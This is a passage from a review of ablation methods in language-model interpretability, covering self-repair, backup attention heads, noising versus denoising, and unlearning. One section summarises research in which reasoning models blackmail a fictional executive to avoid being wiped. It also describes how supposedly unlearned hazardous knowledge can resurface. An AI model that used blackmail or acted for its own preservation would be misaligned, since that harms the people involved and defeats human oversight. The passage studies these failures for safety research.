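At dose 1, the head looks idle because its own support for the answer and its opposition to the core cancel. Removing the core's signal leaves only the support, but the rule that governs the head stays the same. A researcher can try a dose of ½ to distinguish this head from one that switches on only when the signal is gone. Under the linear rule, this head would contribute 1 at that dose, while the other would still contribute 0.

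Ahmad and colleagues describe a "semblance" of self-repair, but the disagreement is partly about words. The head's output changes when the signal disappears, and that change offsets part of the loss, so this is still compensation. They dispute that the model has a separate mechanism that starts up after damage. Ablation understates the component's effect by the same amount either way.

They also argue that this one mechanism explains self-repair in general, which goes beyond their evidence. Apart from the Mary and John test, that evidence comes from one true/false task. They chose the directions in advance, from weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the split of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the rest of the model. Most responses level off at doses beyond −1, where the core's activation goes past the values it naturally takes on the pair.

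Even within the natural range, the line is an approximation. The held-out doses lay between doses that the researchers had already used, so any smooth curve through the existing measurements would have predicted the effects at those doses fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted them better than the single line did. Ahmad and colleagues also do not rule out components elsewhere that have no gain in the intact model and activate only after a removal.

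### Why the estimates for rescaling differ

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether rescaling could account for their results. In three example neurons, each from a different model, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution. Rushing and Nanda reported 30%, but differences between the experiments could account for the gap.

Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with something unrelated, which usually shrinks the stream. Ahmad and colleagues gave the core a value that pointed toward the opposite verdict, so the stream was less likely to shrink, and at large doses it sometimes grew. They say that their check does not apply to deletions.

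The percentages also measure different things. Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a head's direct effect rescaling made up for in the final logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of one neuron's change was due to rescaling. The second percentage can be small even when the first is large. For example, if rescaling makes everything 2% larger, a logit of 10 rises by 0.2, which can offset much of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5, but a neuron's contribution of −1 changes by only 0.02.

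### Choosing what to put in place of the removed output

Researchers often treat zero, mean and resampling ablation as three ways of doing the same thing. On the dose axis they can be quite different. Take the core neuron from before, with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on its false twin, and suppose that every other pair in the dataset has the same two values:

| Method | Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false twin |
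|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling ablation | 6 or 2 | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 |

Zero ablation here doubles the signal's strength on both statements and reverses its direction on the true one. It would remove the signal only if zero happened to lie midway between the two activations.

Mean ablation looks ideal in the table because every pair there is identical, but real pairs vary. If another pair had activations of 5.5 and 4.5, the same replacement value of 4 would give its true statement a dose of −2. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. In GPT-2 small, it was neutral on average for both name movers they tested, but it pushed one outside its natural range on 40% of pairs and the other on 8%.

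Resampling from the same task has a roughly even chance of leaving the signal unchanged or reversing it. Averaging over many draws hides this, but any single draw may do something very different from removing the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore argue that some of the variation between draws comes from differences in how much the signal was changed, not from noise in the model's response.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt performance. The replacement can delete information that later components need, or it can "spoof" those components by giving them false information. For example, resampling a name mover's output may insert a name from a different sentence, and the model may then do worse than if it had received no name at all. Li and Janson argue that a measure of a component's importance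 should count the effect of deletion and as little of the effect of spoofing as possible.

Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the single constant that does the least damage on average over the task, where damage is how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. They find this constant by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it step by step to reduce the damage. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, which cannot do less damage than the best one. Resampling uses many values, and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best single value.

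The methods gave very different results on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, again on the Mary and John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. A paper that used zero ablation could therefore report the same component as nine times as important as a paper that used the optimal constant would.

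The choice of ablation method also affects which components look most important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt that differs only in its names. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, optimal ablation scored 0.91, mean and resampling ablation 0.83 each, and zero ablation 0.59. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable standard for this task, but it works only where researchers can construct such prompts.

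Optimal ablation does not get rid of self-repair. Later components still respond to the constant, and because the method picks the constant that does the least harm, it may pick one that the rest of the model can compensate for. It measures how much performance the model must lose without information from the component, and this loss can be much smaller than the component's contribution in an ordinary run. The final divisor can also still change. Rushing and Nanda suggest that researchers who want to keep rescaling out of the result freeze the divisor at its original value, or at least avoid zero ablation, which tends to change it most.

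## Which components does single removal miss, and how can they be found?

Single removal misses a component when another can do the same job just as well, whatever value replaces the removed one. If either head A or head B is enough to produce the answer, removing just one of them changes nothing. An experimenter who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would eliminate the answer.

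If the answer requires both head A and head B, removing either one destroys it, so single removal finds both. The opposite experiment, which starts with both heads broken and repairs one at a time, misses them because repairing only one doesn't bring the answer back.

| Arrangement | Break A in a working run | Repair A in a broken run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | No change | Answer returns |
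| A and B are both needed | Answer is lost | No change |

### Noising and denoising

Researchers can use activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another, to test whether the component is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model should answer with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one. Noising tests necessity by copying the component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and checking whether the model stops answering "Rome". Denoising tests sufficiency by copying the clean output into the corrupted run and checking whether the model now answers "Rome".

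Noising, which disrupts one component at a time in a normal run, finds every input to an AND arrangement, where all the inputs are needed. It can miss the inputs to an OR arrangement, where any one is enough. Denoising finds all of these by restoring one component at a time in a disrupted run. Most studies use noising, so they are most likely to miss redundant components.

Denoising can also miss the early steps of a computation, because a late component's clean output can restore the whole behaviour by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising flags both the head and the neuron. Denoising flags only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the result of the head's work.

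Noising is a remove-one test, and denoising is an add-one test in which the bare system is the model running on the corrupted prompt. The two results therefore differ by the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves this for activation patching:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

In the Mary and John circuit, the backup name movers score low under noising because the interaction is negative for them. Denoising leaves the interaction out, but the heads that detect a repeated name then score near zero because they matter only when others are active too.

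How much this changes a study's conclusions depends on the prompts. The same paper ranked every attention head in several models by both methods and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means they were identical. In GPT-2 small, agreement was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. On the Mary and John task, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In larger models, agreement fell as low as 0.10.

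The paper also explains this pattern by showing that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far the rest of the model moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the prompts are nearly identical, the first two are small and the effects are almost additive. An experimenter can make single-component results more trustworthy by choosing similar prompts, but the results then cover only the feature that differs between them.

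Artificial test cases can make the problem look smaller than it is. Some researchers test their methods on small transformers compiled directly from a program, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and pair of prompts, so a method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Sorting connections into gates

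Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute their own amount. Noising and denoising both find these inputs. By searching for a circuit once with each method and comparing the results, a researcher can therefore sort the connections between components:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Gate |
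|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

Chen and colleagues checked the sorting into AND, OR and ADDER gates on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two changed the output much more than removing one.

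OR gates almost always joined connections from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that an OR gate links interchangeable parts. AND gates usually joined connections from heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than either OR or AND gates, which is evidence that many of the important effects in this circuit are additive.

OR gates also help explain why repeated searches of the same model can return different circuits. A search that deletes connections one at a time will delete the first input it tests to an OR gate, because the output stays the same, and then keep the second, which has become essential. The order of the search therefore determines which input it keeps. Chen and colleagues ran searches with 30 different seeds and found that circuits from noising alone varied more than circuits from the combined method.

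The labels depend partly on how the researcher runs the search. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising results and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits about the same size, but the number of gates of each type still varied with the search algorithm. They also acknowledge that their fuller circuits reproduce the model's ordinary behaviour no better than the usual ones. However, deleting a circuit from the model does more damage if the circuit includes all the inputs to each OR gate.

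### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone studied language models. On a counterfactual account of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers rely on this account and so face the same difficulties.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit at once, the break is overdetermined. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so the simple test identifies neither as a cause. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, so the test fails to identify it as a cause even though it broke the bottle.

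Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, and says that ordinary ablation would find the primary component but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would hide the primary component too. Heimersheim and Nanda think most backups are imperfect enough to leave the primary component visible. The name movers are nearly an exception, since removing all three reduced the margin by only about 11% in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

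Overdetermination is harder to detect because single removals may not reveal any of the components involved. Mueller imagines two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one alone barely changes the third, so an experimenter may dismiss both as unimportant. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single removals will miss the more redundant kinds more often, making the resulting picture of the model biased as well as incomplete.

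Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add, so each one's share is measurable. In GPT-2 small, the effects of MLP1 and MLP2 overlapped and were not additive, but removing either one still did visible damage. The evidence for partial redundancy is therefore strong, while the case where removing any single component has no visible effect is mostly theoretical.

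Removing one component at a time can miss components that matter even when there is no self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) constructs examples in which copying any one component's output between prompts flips the model's decision, but removing any one component does not. For instance, suppose a model answers yes when its score is above zero, and two components each contribute 3 on one prompt and −1 on another, giving scores of 6 and −2. Copying one component's output from the first prompt into the second raises the second score from −2 to 2, which flips the answer. Removing one component leaves scores of 3 and −1, so neither answer changes.

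Neither component responds to the other. Copying measures the difference between a component's contributions on two prompts, and removal measures its contribution on one of them. Khemais proves that neither quantity limits the other. A component can therefore look decisive in one test and dispensable in the other without having a backup.

### Can ordinary controls deal with redundancy?

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) replies that every science that learns by intervening has to deal with overdetermined causes. Neuroscientists, for example, develop controls for similar problems when they stimulate part of a brain. Suppose a grease fire and a lightning strike both set a house alight, and either would have burned it down. An investigator with a time machine could go back, prevent one of them and watch what happens. Researchers can effectively do this with a language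 model, because they can run the same model on the same input as often as they like. Yetman adds that finding two sufficient causes is itself an explanation of the behaviour.

This reply is right in principle, but the investigator needs one more run than the example suggests. If the house burns down in a run without the grease fire and again in a run without the lightning, the two may have been redundant causes, or neither may have mattered because a third cause was enough to burn it down. The investigator can distinguish these cases only by preventing both in the same run.

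Some philosophers have repaired the definition of a cause in a similar way. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that lets the tester keep other facts as they actually were. In the preemption case, the tester keeps Billy's rock from hitting anything, as actually happened. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the same definition and tests its method on both preemption and overdetermination.

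Gong and colleagues did something very similar when they removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs. But holding facts fixed does not separate two causes that acted at the same time. If Billy's and Suzy's rocks hit the bottle together, it still breaks when either throw is removed, and stays intact only when both are. The definition then counts the pair of throws as the cause, but an experimenter still has to find the pair.

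Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impossible as the sets get larger. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. The three name movers and eight backups together form one of more than nine quadrillion possible sets of eleven. Yetman's reply therefore answers the objection in principle, but researchers still need a way to narrow the search.

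### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues narrow it by starting from components that the researcher already knows about, which they call the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become more important once the primary set is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove one candidate and measure how much the logits change.
3. Put the candidate back, remove the whole primary set, and record the logits as a new baseline.
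4. Remove the candidate as well, and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank all the candidates by the result.

A head with an effect of 0.5 in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, and ranks below a head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.09, which scores 0.08. Effect size here is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore counts as no effect, which is sensible because the probabilities stay the same.

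The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, not the number of combinations. With the three name movers as the primary set, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, and scoring them took less than six seconds on one graphics processor. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took six minutes.

Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement can be essential. Their proof uses a small example with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both active at a level of 1. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and let the output be

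output = q + (1 − q) × b

When the primary set is present, the output is 1 regardless of b, so removing b or changing it slightly has no effect. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three values alone will be the same for both. When the primary set is removed, the output equals b. Removing b then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

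This shows only that such scores can fail. Real backups are rarely completely dormant, and a researcher may have other information about the intact model, such as which tokens an attention head attends to.

### Interactions among more than two components

The growth in a candidate's effect also has an exact meaning in terms of interactions. For a candidate u and a primary set of two components, s and t,

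effect of u after removal = effect of u alone + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

The first two interactions each involve one primary component. The last is what remains after accounting for all the smaller terms. These interactions measure losses instead of scores, so the sign for a pair is the opposite of the earlier one, and substitutes have a positive interaction.

A backup might do nothing unless both s and t are missing, and then supply 2 logits. Removing it with only s or only t reveals nothing, so both pair interactions are zero and all 2 logits belong to the three-way term. Testing every pair would miss this backup, but conditional co-ablation would find it by removing s and t together. With larger primary sets, the sum includes every interaction between the candidate and any group of primary components. The method measures this sum without working out the separate terms.

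Higher-order terms mattered little for the name movers. A version of the method that used only pairs found the backups almost as well, though it needed 567 runs and the full method needed 283.

### Recovering the known backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues checked whether it ranked the eight documented backup name movers above the other 133 candidates. They scored each ranking by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

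| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Pairing each of the 8 backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs. Conditional co-ablation ranked the backup above the other head in about 1,001 of these pairs. The best intact-model score in the table did so in about 708, a fraction of 0.665. With only eight backups, chance alone can produce fairly high fractions. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, 5% of the results were above 0.67, so 0.665 is weak evidence that the intact-model score identifies backups better than chance.

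Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the first eight heads on the list were documented backups, and only about six of the first twenty. Some of the others may also help with the repair, since the documented list may be incomplete.

The result depended on removing the name movers specifically. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in how much damage removing them did, how much they changed the output, and their depth in the model. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40. So a certain amount of damage is not enough on its own to make the backups more important.

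This test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing them. They chose heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were also documented backups. Conditional co-ablation found the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

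The researchers also ran a simulation with a planted right answer, using four primary components, 100 nearly dormant backups and 100 irrelevant parts. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.90, compared with 0.42 and 0.51 for two measures based on the intact state. As the researchers added noise, the method's score fell from 0.95 to 0.63. The simulation is a good check on the logic, but it tested simulated effects rather than parts of a trained network.

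The real backups can also be found without removing the primary set. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name gave 0.96. The proof does not cover these scores because they use more than a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect. However, the attention score requires knowing in advance what a name mover does, and heads that are active together may not do the same job.

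### Completing the circuit

A complete circuit should respond to the removal of components as the full model does. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full model, then from the circuit alone, with every head outside it replaced by its average output. They recorded how much the margin between the names dropped each time. The difference between the two drops measures the circuit's incompleteness.

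Without the backups, the incompleteness was 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. The documented circuit's incompleteness was 0.30. But low incompleteness doesn't prove that the heads are the right ones. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup.

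### Other models and the need for a starting point

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Each input contained a random sequence of tokens twice, and induction heads helped the models predict the second copy. The researchers took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used each method to choose ten more. They then removed all fourteen and compared the damage with that from removing the primary set plus ten random heads.

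Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. But removing the heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did more damage still in three of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B. One gradient-based score from the intact model also did slightly better than conditional co-ablation when averaged across model families, at 6.9 times the random damage compared with 6.7.

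These results are therefore much weaker evidence for the method than the recovery of the name-mover backups. They also measure damage, and removing a head can cause damage because the head was important all along. In a more direct test, the researchers held individual heads at their original outputs after a removal to measure how much repair each one provided. The ranking by growth agreed with the amount of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

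The method's main limitation is that the researcher must supply the primary set. A partial set can be enough, since supplying only one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94 and supplying two gave 0.97. Including the wrong heads is more harmful. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

Altering only part of a set may work less well in other cases. In the true/false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, altering one core neuron produced a weaker response than altering both. In Gemma 2 9B, reversing the signal in both core neurons made two of four opposing neurons switch to a supporting role.

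If two primary components each fully compensate for the other's removal, single removal will not reveal either one, and conditional co-ablation has no components to start from. Denoising could supply the first candidates, because it can detect both inputs to an OR arrangement. A researcher could then remove those candidates together and look for other components whose effects grow. Gong and colleagues did not test this combination of methods, and they treat finding the primary set as a separate problem.

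## Do safety conclusions drawn from single removals hold?

Missing a backup component matters most when someone relies on an ablation to call a model safe. They might claim, in increasing order of strength, that a component contributes to an unwanted behaviour, that it is necessary for that behaviour, or that removing it makes the model safe. The last claim also requires that nothing else restores the behaviour, either immediately or after further training.

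### Sentences that the model writes again

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety researchers read it for the reasons behind a model's actions. To test whether one sentence mattered, a researcher can remove it and everything after it, let the model continue with a different sentence, and compare the outcomes. But the model may express the same idea a few lines later, which is also compensation, though it happens in the text rather than in the residual stream.

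Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80% of runs that contain a certain plan and in 10% of runs that don't. If a researcher removes the plan and the model writes it again 90% of the time, the blackmail rate falls only to 73% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%). The plan then appears to account for only 7 percentage points of the blackmail rate, although keeping it out altogether would lower the rate by 70.

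Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, corrected for this in a fictional blackmail scenario. An AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence in those chains.

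Their ordinary measure compares the outcomes with the original sentence to the outcomes when a dissimilar sentence takes its place. To find out how persistent an idea is, they resample repeatedly:

1. Regenerate the text from the target sentence onward.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is close enough, move to that sentence and regenerate from there.
4. Stop when no close match appears, and count the rounds that the idea survived.

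The count is the sentence's resilience. A stricter measure of importance then uses only the continuations in which the idea never comes back.

Self-preservation sentences, in which the model declares that it must survive, had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their effect was still tiny in the check for compensation, which measured it once the sentences stayed out. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, that is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also left the blackmail rate almost unchanged.

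The check did change the results for other sentences. Every category of sentence looked about equally important on the ordinary measure, but sentences that formulate a plan stood out as more important on the stricter one, as one would expect if the model usually rewrites a deleted plan.

A weakness of the stricter measure is that it selects continuations by what the model writes later. If something else leads the model away from blackmail, the model will also never write the blackmail plan again, so part of the measured effect may be due to that other cause. This would usually inflate an effect, so the near-zero result for self-preservation is more reliable than the result for plans. The measure also shows only how much the outcomes changed, not in which direction, so a large value could reflect a shift from blackmail to a veiled threat.

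The evidence therefore supports the claim that plans contribute to blackmail. It also suggests that self-preservation sentences contribute little and are not necessary, so a developer who filtered them out should not expect a safer model. It doesn't show that self-preservation itself is irrelevant, since the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt and could influence the model even if its reasoning never mentions self-preservation. Macar and colleagues therefore say their result is not definitive, though they think a motive that mattered in such a complex situation would probably show up in the reasoning.

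In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied increasingly long openings of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The wrong answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Removing single sentences would have revealed little, even though the hint had biased the reasoning throughout.

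The result also depends on what the researcher inserts, much as it does for ablations inside the model. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other chains of thought, had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets blackmail stopped completely. A researcher who had tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that doubt doesn't affect the decision.

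### Recovery from damaged inputs

Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt, which raises the question of whether particular heads do the repair. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a small model, with ten layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, to continue number sequences, using only clean sequences. When they then replaced 10% of the numbers with zeros, the model still predicted the next number correctly 94.9% of the time.

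Next, they disabled heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to all earlier positions. The table gives the accuracy with all eight heads of a layer disabled, averaged over the ten layers.

| Numbers replaced | Accuracy with all heads working | Accuracy with one layer's heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

Garg and Beck conclude that repair does not depend on any one layer's heads. At light damage (10%), the average accuracy supports this. It would have been about 85% if losing one layer had reduced accuracy to zero and losing any of the other nine had made no difference. At 30% damage, however, the average loss of 2 points could come from one layer whose loss lowers accuracy by 20 points and nine whose loss has no effect.

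The experiment also can't rule out that heads in two layers compensate for each other, because it never disabled both sets at once. So the heads of a single layer are probably not necessary for repair, but they may well contribute to it. The model has only 4 million parameters, and Garg and Beck did not repeat the head removals in the language models they studied.

### Knowledge that survives its removal

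Unlearning methods are meant to remove some of a trained model's knowledge, such as personal data or information that could help with weapons, without retraining the model from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. Many methods first locate the parts of the model that matter for the forget set and then change only those parts.

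Redundant components can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose components A and B both store a fact the model should not reveal, and a search for where the fact is stored finds only A. Further training could teach A to produce a refusal strong enough to override B's output. The model would then stop stating the fact and pass a test for its removal, but the fact would still be in B's weights, and later training that weakens the refusal could expose it again.

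Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, tried to prevent this by using the AND, OR and ADDER gates that the same group had identified by comparing noising with denoising. The gate determines which inputs a method has to change:

| Gate | To remove a behaviour | To preserve a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Change at least one input | Keep every input |
| OR | Change every input | Keep at least one input |
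| ADDER | Change every input | Keep every input |

CLUE finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and writes both as logical formulas. It then uses a standard solver to look for an assignment that breaks the first circuit and preserves the second. Suppose the unwanted behaviour needs either component A or component B, while the wanted one needs both B and C. The method must change A and keep C, but B is in conflict because both behaviours use it. CLUE first trains components like A on the forget set alone, then trains the conflicting ones on both sets together.

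In one test, the researchers made a 7-billion-parameter model forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks while protecting its ability to judge whether a film review is positive. They compared CLUE with ordinary training of the whole model and with WAGLE, an earlier method that locates important weights.

| Method | Parameters changed | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on unrelated tasks |
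|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Whole-model training | 100% | 32.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE reduced accuracy on the four-option hazardous questions to near the 25% expected from guessing, and it protected the chosen task best. But accuracy on unrelated tasks fell by more than 23 points, and CLUE changed 58% of the parameters, too many for the removal to be called precise. When the researchers protected more tasks, general ability suffered less, but the model also forgot less because more components were in conflict. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports the related finding that, with the data and algorithms fixed, models whose representations overlapped less gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

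These scores support the claim that the located components contribute to the hazardous answers, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone. A model can give the same answers whether it has lost a fact or still stores it but doesn't output it.

Testing for real erasure is difficult because researchers don't normally know where a model stores a fact. Using one localisation method to grade another would only measure whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the storage place in advance. They further trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They split the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be retained, and let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

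Boglioni and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods did well when judged only by the models' answers. But the methods were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details they were meant to erase could resurface. When the researchers gave a simple method the correct weights, it erased the details well and made them much harder to recover. So accurate localisation helps, at least when it finds all the weights that store the details. Finding them all is easier here than it would normally be, because the experiment keeps the two sets of details in separate weights. Knowledge from ordinary training may be spread over many components that also do other work.

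Two other studies found that models that behave similarly can retain very different amounts of knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), models that had undergone standard unlearning quickly regained the lost ability with further training. The researchers then trained a model from random weights to imitate an unlearned one. The copy behaved the same way but regained the ability much more slowly, perhaps because the original had kept traces in its weights that the copy never acquired.

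*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steered unwanted knowledge into a designated part of a model during training and then removed that part. The model needed about seven times as much further training to regain the knowledge as a model treated with a standard unlearning method after training. It needed as much as a model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude the unwanted material. This is strong evidence that the removed part was necessary for the knowledge. But even the model trained on filtered data could learn the material later, so removal alone doesn't make a model safe if other people can train it further.

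### Components that move during training

CLUE locates its components once, before it changes the model, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the location of knowledge as only one input in deciding which parameters to update, and asks whether that decision should change later. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the CLUE team and two other researchers tested whether the components that matter before further training are still the ones that matter during it.

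Researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on tasks such as arithmetic, Boolean logic and choosing the right pronoun, while trying to preserve the models' ability to answer general science questions. At intervals, they searched again for each task's circuit and measured how much it had changed by adding up the changes in every connection's effect.

The circuits changed in every task, even when the model already answered the training examples correctly. On most tasks, connections in the attention layers changed more than those in the MLPs. The circuits for tasks that rely on attention, such as continuing a repeated pattern, therefore changed more than those for tasks that rely on facts, which models store largely in MLPs.

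Some of this movement may be noise in the search. When the researchers compared circuits found from two random samples of the same data in the same model, attention circuits agreed less than MLP circuits, so less reliable measurements could explain part of why attention circuits moved more.

The more informative test, which doesn't depend on measuring movement, compared three ways of training Mistral 7B: updating all parameters, updating only the 800 components that the search had located, and updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, updating the located components gave better accuracy than updating everything, but updating random ones worked about as well. The benefit apparently came from changing fewer components rather than from choosing the right ones. Without the random control, the experiment would have seemed to show that localisation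 worked.

Chen and colleagues also varied how many components they trained on the arithmetic task. They report that located components began to outperform random ones at around 3,000 to 3,500, but by then training was updating nearly 80% of the model's components. The advantage was at most a few points. Accuracy on the science questions stayed near 25% with either choice, which is chance level for four options, so these runs provide little evidence about whether localisation protects other abilities.

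Many unlearning papers nonetheless report that localisation beats random choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because those papers mostly study factual knowledge, whose circuits move less. To test this, they made a model unlearn either hazardous biology or the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. The table gives the share of forget-set questions that the model got wrong afterwards.

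| Components updated | Hazardous biology | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 87.3% |
| Random | 71.6% | 95.2% |
| Located | 73.6% | 95.5% |

Located components beat random ones by 2.0 points for biology and by only 0.3 for the pattern skill. This fits the explanation, although two tasks are limited evidence. Chen and colleagues call the success on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness". That seems too strong, because if factual circuits do stay in place, a map of them remains useful.

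A circuit search can therefore support the claim that a component contributes to a behaviour in the current model. The arithmetic result is evidence against assuming that later training needs to change the located components in particular, since changing random ones worked about as well. It also gives no reason to assume that a safety measure tied to the located components will keep working after further training.

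The researchers found that a map made from the finished model worked better. They trained the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit, then returned to the original model and updated only those components. Accuracy improved substantially on both arithmetic and the science questions. This supports their view that the earlier map was out of date, but the method isn't practical as it stands, because a developer must first train the whole model to learn which components to train.

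## Do gains measured one change at a time add up in pretraining?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. An ablation at this stage compares models trained from scratch with and without a component, so the other weights can adapt to its absence throughout training.

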